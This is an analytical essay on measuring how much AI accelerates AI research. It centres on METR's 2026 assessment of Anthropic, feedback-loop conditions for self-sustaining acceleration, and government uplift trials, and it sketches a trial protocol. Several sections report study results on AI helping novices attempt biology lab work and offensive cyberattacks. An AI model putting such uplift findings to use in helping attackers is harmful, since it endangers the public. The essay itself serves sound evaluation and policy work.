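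Training compute could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, new ideas would bring little until the lab had the chips to use them. The notes for a talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, add that labs may have to retrain a model from scratch to benefit from a new algorithm, but conclude that none of these obstacles is decisive. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly expect compute limits and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work to reduce the acceleration without preventing it.

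Agents use chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents double a lab's labour but take a fifth of its experiment compute, algorithmic progress is √(2 × 0.8), or 1.26, times as fast, instead of 1.41 times. An uplift trial would not measure this loss, because taking chips from other experiments doesn't slow the participants' tasks.

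Tadepalli instead concludes from the same dependence that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more experiment compute, since the extra ideas are of little use without it. Under Greenblatt's weights, quadrupling labour alone makes algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling experiment compute as well makes it 4 times as fast. Someone comparing the lab before and after might credit AI with the whole gain. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the growth in compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. But if the lab bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, some of that gain is arguably still an effect of AI. A government could limit that effect by restricting compute, which is the policy Tadepalli favours.

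METR saw internal data that none of these people had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as finding no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, including in experiment compute. This is probably the best evidence against a hard limit in the near future, but it is not strong, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

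### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A one-off speedup raises the pace of progress, but the better models that result may speed up researchers further. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from the looser term "recursive self-improvement".

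Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Judging from past data, making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. They put the return to research at about 1, so the next 2.7x improvement takes 2.7 times the effort to arrive at the same pace. The loop therefore sustains itself if 6.5 extra points multiply research effort by 2.7, or about 15% per point.

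There is almost no direct evidence on this number, so the estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a 4x gain in a survey for the Mythos Preview system card. Spreading a 4x gain over 16 points gives 9% per point, below the 15% needed.

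The 4x is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. With labour weighted at one half, a 4x gain in labour becomes a 2x gain in effort, or 4% per point. That is an average, and they think the effect per point has grown. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve 10x a year, the highest estimate they cite, while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. Their 9% would then be above the threshold, but the adjusted 4% would still be below it. Research effort has probably more than tripled each year since labs began running agents on a large scale, which would raise the threshold again. Their calculation is evidence that the loop was weaker than the most dramatic forecasts assumed, but it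 is less convincing evidence that the loop was safely below the threshold.

Even a loop that sustains itself for a while could stall. If a training run has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, it could at most halve the computing power the run needs. After that, progress would depend entirely on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. However, their calibration leaves out a financial loop in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips.

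Their list of missing data includes experiments that labs could run. A lab could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute to measure how well one replaces the other, though they note this would be expensive. The lab could instead vary the amount of AI labour rather than the number of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

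They also want a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity, similar to METR's comparison of a new model with an old one. If labour has half the weight in research effort, a 15% gain in research effort corresponds to a 32% gain in labour. A trial of two models one ECI point apart would therefore need to detect a reduction of about 24% in the time tasks take. METR's second trial was precise enough to detect an effect of that size, but only for the programming tasks it covered.

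## The 2026 outside assessment of research speed at Anthropic

An institute could also measure how fast a lab's models are improving and try to infer how much of any acceleration comes from AI, rather than timing researchers and then estimating how their speed affects the whole lab. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

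### What METR could see

The assessment was small compared with a trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a short news summary, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

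METR got most of what it asked for. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, but thezvi reproduces the summary that METR could publish, which includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them
- the computing power used in different parts of training, along with headcount and spending on AI agents
- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, both in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes)
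- staff surveys about uplift, counts of code and pull requests, and documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of data requests. METR also described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two know the most at the company about measuring acceleration. METR reached its own conclusions, but it depended on Anthropic employees to find and explain much of the evidence.

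Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers often can't check the evidence behind those conclusions.

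### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Plotted against time, the scores of Anthropic's models rise roughly in a straight line that becomes steeper around October 2025. The acceleration is the ratio between the two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

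METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. By this estimate, Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks about as much in one year as they previously had in two. For example, if they had been gaining 8 points a year, they would then have gained 15.2.

Three of the models behind this estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, and that METR knew them only as Models 2, 3 and 4. These models explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the old rate. Testing that argument properly required inside access, and this is one of the clearest benefits of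 such access.

Anyone who repeats this exercise with unreleased models could also overestimate the speed of progress by dating models inconsistently. Suppose a lab releases each model four months after training ends. If analysts date the old models by release and the newest by the end of training, 16 months of progress will appear to have taken 12, and a lab that hasn't accelerated will seem to be moving 1.33 times as fast.

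The estimate also depends on choices about the analysis:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7x |
| METR's main estimate, including them | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's estimates under alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2x (plausibly 1.3x to 3x) |

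METR varied the statistical method and the set of benchmarks, and left out particular models. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that covered the report in a podcast, says almost every version came out around 2x. So the 1.1x result is probably an outlier, though at least one defensible analysis shows hardly any acceleration.

Unlike the other figures in the table, the 2x in the last row is METR's judgement of the current pace on "well-specified tasks", based on everything it saw. The 1.9x describes average growth in benchmark scores over the past year. METR's team disagreed, but most of the staff on the project came to believe the 2x figure. They had expected a lower one because ideas get harder to find and progress relies heavily on growing computing power, so METR thought a large acceleration would need remarkable growth in some other input. Its conclusion is a little more persuasive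 because the researchers weren't trying to confirm what they already believed.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth in compute explains only steady progress. If a lab's training compute quadruples every year, that growth adds about the same number of index points each year. Compute could explain a doubling in the pace only if its growth rate had also risen, and METR had the records to check that it hadn't.

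The remaining possible causes are data, algorithms, and the people and machines that produce them. METR's full analysis estimated how much each cause contributed. 80,000 Hours reports that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR thought these couldn't explain why it had lasted. A single breakthrough should raise the scores once, and growth would then return to its old rate unless the lab kept finding more.

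METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace. If the acceleration is only 1.3x, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is 3x, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace. The 80% estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

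Some of the supporting evidence is public. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas, and one described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". They said AI mostly helps people rather than doing research by itself, although several saw early signs of it contributing autonomously to model training.

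The timing also gives some evidence that AI caused the acceleration, which 80,000 Hours points out began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. This evidence is limited because the acceleration began in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. METR is least confident that AI was responsible in that period. The 80% applies to October 2026, and METR believes that AI's share grew over the year.

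Trends in benchmark scores have also changed for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of AI capability it tested, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A similar change in training methods could produce a bend like Anthropic's even if AI had not done much of the research.

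A control group would help separate these causes, but no lab can serve as one because the obvious candidates, other frontier labs, started using coding agents heavily at around the same time. METR could only compare Anthropic with its own past. He et al. studied developers who adopted AI at different times, whereas METR had one company and one change in trend.

The public account is also clearer about training compute than about the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share depends on experiment compute, so METR's statement about training compute doesn't address that estimate. METR may well have considered experiment compute in the full report, but without that analysis outsiders can't tell whether METR and Tadepalli disagree about the facts or only about how to credit AI for extra chips.

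### Polls that doubled in a few months

Anthropic's staff reported a 12x gain in informal Slack polls. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported a gain about half as large.

METR gave these quick answers little weight as a measure of the whole company's speed, but said that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. In Cotra's model, 12x corresponds to an overall pace of about 2.2x, which is consistent with a doubling, but much lower answers would be too. The earlier 6x would give 1.7x, and if staff had overstated their gain threefold, the true 4x would give 1.5x. All three overall paces are within METR's range.

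The rise between the polls may be more informative than either poll's result if people exaggerate by a similar factor each time. But the polls may have had different respondents, and people who have just been given a better model may be especially impressed by it.

### Whether the benchmarks exaggerate

METR lists several reasons it could be overestimating the acceleration. AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Naam's criticism of benchmarks mainly concerns what agents can do rather than how quickly they are improving. But he also finds the gap between forecasts and real work is growing, which would be a reason to discount AECI's growth as well as its level.

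METR's baseline may also be too low. METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case ordinary progress would look like acceleration. If the normal rate in the earlier example were 10 points a year instead of 8, the same 15.2 points would be an acceleration of only 1.5x. The lower estimate from all developers' models, 1.4x, also suggests that the baseline is too low. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs, which would make rivals' scores a misleading standard. Tadepalli used public data to check whether the baseline was too low. 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it. He accepts that the acceleration is real but disputes how much of it AI caused.

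METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and more automation of research could raise them again. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. 80,000 Hours notes that growth in mathematics test scores hasn't sped up much, although AI systems have begun solving famous open problems.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and computing power, interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. He finds an acceleration of about 1.4x after allowing for that jump. In the earlier example, if 4 of the 15.2 points came from the jump, the remaining 11.2 would be 1.4 times the old 8.

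Ord's reading doesn't conflict with METR's finding about compute. Training compute can grow at a steady average rate but reach the models in large steps, and a measured year that includes one of those steps looks fast. Later models provide the best test, because the effect of a single jump on the measured slope should fade as they arrive. The estimate instead rose from 1.7x to 1.9x when METR added the newest internal models. This is some evidence against a single jump, but the change is small compared with the interval around the 1.9x estimate.

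The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a fair answer to the claim that METR's conclusion is wrong, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's judgement, because it depends on evidence that critics such as Ord can't see.

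### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, is also its responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy. In his full statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he defends the redactions on safety as well as commercial grounds, arguing that the risks that worry METR would get worse if rivals used the redacted details to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and calls this a tradeoff that Anthropic is still assessing. He also says many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

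McCandlish's argument is plausible for some of the material. A table showing which algorithmic changes had worked would help a competitor. It is less clear how approximate shares of progress credited to compute, data and algorithms would help anyone go faster, although outsiders can't judge how much Anthropic could have published in such summaries without seeing the material. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, whatever its motives.

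METR's other November publication gives a reason for outside access to private documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version of an August report with a private one. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say "about two".

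METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed that threshold.

Reactions to the assessment depended on how much speedup people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. He said he had been seriously wrong and now considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Shlegeris put the chance of it within a year at about one in three. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many of these revisions were overdue. He questioned whether people should react so strongly to the exact points on the AECI graph when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster research for months. He also warned that some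 people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

These forecasts largely follow from METR's result, so they don't independently confirm it. They also assume that the acceleration will continue or grow, which is more doubtful than the claim that it has happened.

thezvi also took up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and argued that legislators should read the full report. Unlike the public, they could then compare METR's conclusion with its evidence. A government institute with the right security arrangements could do the same without a subpoena if Anthropic agreed, and could ask a second team to interpret the same data. That would be a real check, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

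### What each method can find out

The assessment estimates the pace at which a lab's models improve, which is the quantity that matters most for policy. Estimating that pace from a trial requires assumptions about the value of each task, the weight of labour and the supply of compute. The assessment doesn't need these assumptions, because the measured pace already reflects any bottleneck that slows the lab. It also uses existing records that go back to before the acceleration began, and nobody has to work without AI. It will still work if agents begin to do whole projects alone, when a trial may have no person left to time.

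A trial is much better than METR's assessment at showing cause, because random assignment rules out other explanations all at once, such as a new training method or a larger cluster. METR had to rule them out one at a time and could have missed one. A trial's result is also easier to publish, because the average time saved on a set of tasks reveals little about how a lab trains its models. Another team can also rerun a trial on new people, but a second assessment of Anthropic would have to use the same history.

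A small trial could also test the staff's 12x. In METR's first trial, 246 tasks gave a standard error of 0.08 on the log scale. If lab tasks varied as much, 20 of them would give about 0.28, and a measured speedup of 12x would have a 95% interval of roughly 7x to 22x, which would rule out the 2x or 3x that a sceptic might expect. If each task took an hour with AI, the ten in the control arm would take 120 hours by hand, or a day and a half each for ten researchers. The lab would have to fix the tasks beforehand and choose ones that people would have done without AI. Otherwise the trial could confirm the 12x and still be little evidence of how much extra research the lab was getting done.

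## Uplift trials that governments have already run or paid for

An institute that wanted to run a trial at a lab would need people who have run one before. The British government has paid for uplift trials since 2024, and a US national laboratory has run a small one. Most of these trials tested beginners or members of the public, usually to find out whether AI would help someone cause harm. The British government also studied its own programmers, which seems to be the closest any government has come to a trial on software staff, but that study had no control group.

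### Would AI help an attacker?

British spending on these studies has grown quickly. An early contract notice, the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Human Uplift Study* (2024), covered a platform and recruitment help for a single study. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses AISI, then bought laboratory studies of AI's usefulness in biology (*Human Uplift Studies*, 2024). Imperial College Projects won the £210,281 contract to develop a randomised trial with AISI for people with varying biology expertise, according to a copy of the notice on the procurement website Stotles (*Human Uplift Studies*). DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a £950,000 tender from the same month, included support for uplift studies, and a further series of them was priced at £692,955 (DSIT, 2025).

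The largest purchase was a contract for participants and a platform, which DSIT (2025) announced in September 2025. Stotles lists its value as £5 million and its supplier as Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. The contract covers about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 participants spending about four hours each, and another 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects its users. The uplift studies alone would take roughly 16,000 hours of participants' time, so AISI can evidently organise randomised trials on a large scale.

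The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published only some of the results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can make an effect look larger than it is. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, which is 2.7 times as many. AISI also mentions internal laboratory studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard tasks, but gives no comparison with a control group.

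AISI commissioned its best documented trial from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people of varying skill a set of cybersecurity challenges and let a randomly chosen half use AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of the three full challenges. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI.

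On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. These estimates are imprecise. If the trial had 40 novices in each arm and about half finished, the 95% interval would extend about 22 points on either side of the estimate, so even an 18-point difference could be due to chance.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who failed. This could understate the speedup if AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly, because their times would raise the AI group's average while similar people in the control group would have failed and been excluded. A trial on lab staff would have the same problem if many people failed to finish their tasks.

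A much smaller US trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government research centre, which asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day biology procedure using harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial as a pilot. Five people could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

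If AI had made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study was too small for statistical significance, and argue that similar studies should focus on observing where and how AI helps. Those observations would be useful for finding out what to protect against, but they would not give a government a reliable speedup factor.

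### Government studies of productivity

Two British studies tested whether AI makes ordinary work faster or better, which is closer to the question for a lab. The AI Security Institute ran one with the government's new Future of Work Unit and described it in *AI and the future of work*. The study recruited 500 people through Prolific and gave a randomly chosen group of them a leading model from early 2025. The tasks represented four kinds of work common across occupations and needed no specialist knowledge. AI systems marked the answers, and people checked a sample of the marks.

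| Kind of work | Score with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | not significant | not significant |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | +23% | not significant | not significant |
| Organising and planning | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Interpreting information for others | not significant | −42% | +102% |
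| All four together | +25% | not significant | +61% |

The 42% reduction in time is a speedup of 1.72x. The other time results are less clear, but overall, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. This implies that they took about 22% less time (1.25/1.61 = 0.78), assuming AISI used the same answers for all three measures. The pilot may therefore have found an overall speedup of roughly 1.3x but been too small to confirm it. AISI calls all the results preliminary.

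The planning task may be the most relevant to research, where much of the work is choosing what to do next. It required an open-ended proposal, and AISI suggests that AI is weaker at this than at questions with definite answers. Human and AI markers also agreed least on this task, and noisy marking makes a real gain harder to detect. An institute grading research plans would probably have even more trouble, since experts often disagree about which plans are good.

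Another weakness of AISI's points-per-minute measure is that it treats 10 points in five minutes as equal to 20 points in ten. That may be reasonable for routine work, but one carefully designed experiment can be worth more than two mediocre ones.

The other study took place inside the civil service, where the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs digital projects across departments, offered AI coding assistants to public sector programmers from November 2024 to February 2025. GDS's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 56 minutes a working day. In a standard 37-hour week, that would mean doing about 8.3 hours of work in a 7.4-hour day, a speedup of 1.13x.

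The GDS trial had no control arm. It combined usage data with surveys in which people estimated their own time savings, and it didn't follow individuals from one survey to the next. The answer options ranged from 0 to 120 minutes saved, in steps of ten, so nobody could report that AI had slowed them down. In METR's first trial, developers reported saving time even though AI had slowed them down.

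GDS had 2,500 licences and assigned 1,900 of them, of which programmers activated 1,273. The main analysis used 424 survey responses, and if people who found the assistants useless didn't respond, the average saving is too high. On the average day, only 418 of the 1,100 people who had activated GitHub Copilot used it. They accepted about 16% of the lines of code it suggested, and only 39% of survey respondents said they had committed code that an assistant had suggested. The assistants could still have saved time, since they can also help people find information or understand code. GDS itself warns that respondents may have been too optimistic and may have counted some savings twice.

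GDS could have run a randomised trial at little extra cost. Some participants received their licences up to a month late because of their organisations' internal priorities. Allocating the licences in random order would have made this a randomised staggered rollout, with a far larger sample than METR's. However, the month ran into the Christmas holidays, so it would have been a poor time to measure.

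The government went ahead with a wider rollout anyway. The Government Digital Service's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026) describes a programme that offers training and technical support to public sector teams adopting coding assistants, and presents it as building on the trial's positive results. A self-reported gain may be enough to justify buying a cheap tool that most users like, but it would be weak evidence for deciding whether AI research had become dangerously fast.

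### What a long trial costs

The best public figures on what an uplift trial takes to run come from a trial that no government ran. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part in the summer of 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference.

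One of the trial's organisers wrote an essay on its lessons, which METR published. A team of four worked on the trial full time for over a year, designing and testing the laboratory tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the study for eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing a second model with the same participants would add little to the total. The organiser thinks money was less of an obstacle than finding good staff, especially people who can handle the practical side of running a trial, and suggests that government AI institutes could run trials like this.

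A trial on lab staff would avoid some of these costs because it needs no wet laboratory or safety training. But its participants would cost far more than undergraduates, who made up most of the Active Site sample. The organiser also expects studies of experts to be much harder, partly because it is difficult to define success for new research, which has no established procedure to compare against. Ethics review would presumably still be necessary. The Los Alamos researchers had approval from their laboratory's board for human research and written consent from participating employees, and they recommend formal review even where the law doesn't require it.

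Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The RAND trial became outdated even faster. It ended in January 2026, and RAND published the results on 28 May. Less than a month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running two models that were publicly available in April, had solved every challenge from the RAND trial in under an hour, at a total cost of under $20. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never completed some of those challenges in eight hours.

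This second study had no human participants, so it didn't measure uplift. But it shows that a correct result can become a poor guide to policy within months. An institute could shorten the delay by getting ethics approval, tasks and contracts in place before it needs them. The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year, and perhaps more often later, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

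### Problems that recur

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues help us judge whether these difficulties are limited to a few trials. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked for a government and only one for an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about academic and nonprofit experience than about what happens inside labs.

A common problem is that a provider can change a model's safety filters or tools during a trial. If the change reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a system that changed partway through. If some participants get the new version before others, people in the AI group are using different versions at the same time and no longer receive a single treatment.

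Safety filters can affect the result even when they don't change. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The Active Site trial used models with their safety classifiers turned off, so it came closer to measuring what the models could do than the RAND trial, which mostly reflected what the public products allowed. Staff at a lab may use internal versions with fewer restrictions, so a trial that gave them the public product could underestimate their uplift.

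Practitioners also worried about differences in how well people use AI. One said that a novice might gain very little from it but could succeed after six months of practice. Another wanted studies to separate how much AI helps people now from how much it would help once they had learned to use it well. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find mistakes in their experiments. Researchers can test participants' skill in advance and balance it across the arms. Staff at AI labs are probably among the most practised users, which would reduce this problem but make their results a poor guide to anyone else's.

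If people in the control group use AI, a trial will tend to understate AI's effect. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 20% to 50%. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, 26% of that group will succeed, and the measured gain will fall from 30 percentage points to 24. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Active Site gave participants locked-down laptops and blocked AI sites on its network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

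The trials also had trouble setting the right difficulty. At Los Alamos, most of the control arm eventually finished, which left little room for AI to raise the completion rate. In the Active Site trial, only nine of 153 people completed the main sequence, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Almost everyone failed RAND's harder challenges too. Measuring partial progress helps when few people finish. In Active Site's analysis of intermediate steps, people with AI generally seemed to get further, and RAND found that novices gained most on the early questions. Few lab staff would fail at their ordinary tasks, so task time or the quality of the finished work would usually be more informative than whether they succeeded.

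### No published trial on lab staff

As of 4 December 2026, AISI, its American counterpart and the European Union's AI Office do not appear to have published an uplift trial on machine learning researchers or the staff of a frontier lab. They may have run one privately. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial secrecy.

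The American institute has the most obviously relevant plans. CAISI had renamed itself CAISSI by the end of September 2026, and its careers page says its Applied Systems team's work includes studies of how AI affects productivity "across a range of tasks". The team was not hiring at the time. In March, the institute signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without revealing it. CAISI (2026) said the research would inform ways to measure productivity gains and other effects when the underlying data must stay confidential. Such methods could be useful at a lab that doesn't want outsiders to see its work records, although the announcement mentions no trial at one.

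The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, has concentrated on risks other than faster AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for outside help. Five of its six parts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. The office can ask contractors for uplift studies when it needs them, according to a copy of the tender in Auftrag Select's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. None of the parts is devoted to research speed, although a study of it could conceivably come under loss of control.

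In its trends report, AISI said it expected to measure how AI affects the pace of scientific research and how much it helps users with different levels of skill, but it was writing about its chemistry and biology work. It recruited mainly novices and members of the public for its published trials. Extending that work to machine learning would require machine learning researchers, whom AISI couldn't recruit through Prolific and whose employers would have to agree to the trial.

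## How a government trial on frontier-lab staff would work

Once a lab agreed to a trial, a government institute would still have to decide whose work to time, which tasks to randomise, and what people should use when they are randomly assigned to work without the newest AI. No government appears to have published a plan for such a trial, so the protocol below is an illustration. METR and others have used or proposed several of its parts, and the rest is a guess at how the parts could fit together.

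### An illustrative protocol

Suppose the institute wants to know how much a lab's current internal tools speed up its researchers. It invites people at random from each part of the research organisation, because a call for volunteers would mostly attract people with strong views about AI. It also has to define "researcher". OpenAI's figures cover managers and people who build infrastructure, and a trial that enrolled only people who train models could give a very different answer. Anyone may decline, but the lab already logs how much each person uses AI, so the institute can compare those who decline with those who accept. If those who decline use agents three times as much, the estimate is probably too low.

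Each participant lists the work planned for the next two weeks, writes down what would count as finishing each task, and forecasts how long it would take with and without AI. The random draw comes after this, as it did for Becker and colleagues. Developers there chose which tasks to submit, and in METR's second trial many held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In the illustration, the list comes straight from the team's planning software, and a participant who removes an item has to give a reason. The institute sorts the tasks into Epoch AI's six groups, so that the trial covers monitoring runs and analysing results as well as writing code. The institute's own computer makes the draw and reveals the result only when the participant starts a task. The task then stays in the data even if the participant abandons it, recorded as taking at least the time already spent.

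Research questions are harder to randomise because nobody can define in advance what counts as finishing them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton, describes a possible solution called "shadow evaluations", which some of its co-authors at AISI suggested. The team gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. An institute could adapt the method to people by giving staff questions that their lab has answered but not published. The answers would not be in any model's training data, and somebody at the lab would have spent months learning what a good one looks like. This would only work if the staff hadn't seen the answers or heard them from colleagues, which may be hard to ensure in one building.

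Frontier-lab researchers assigned to a control arm without AI may be slower than they were in 2024, because they have also lost some of the human help that was available then. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If the control arm is slower for this reason, the trial would overstate how much AI has added since 2024.

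The illustrative trial therefore uses two comparisons. For most planned tasks, the control arm gets a fixed copy of last year's model. For a smaller set of tasks chosen by the institute, it gets no generative AI. Chan and colleagues also propose a condition in which AI works without people, which they note adds very little cost once people have done the tasks.

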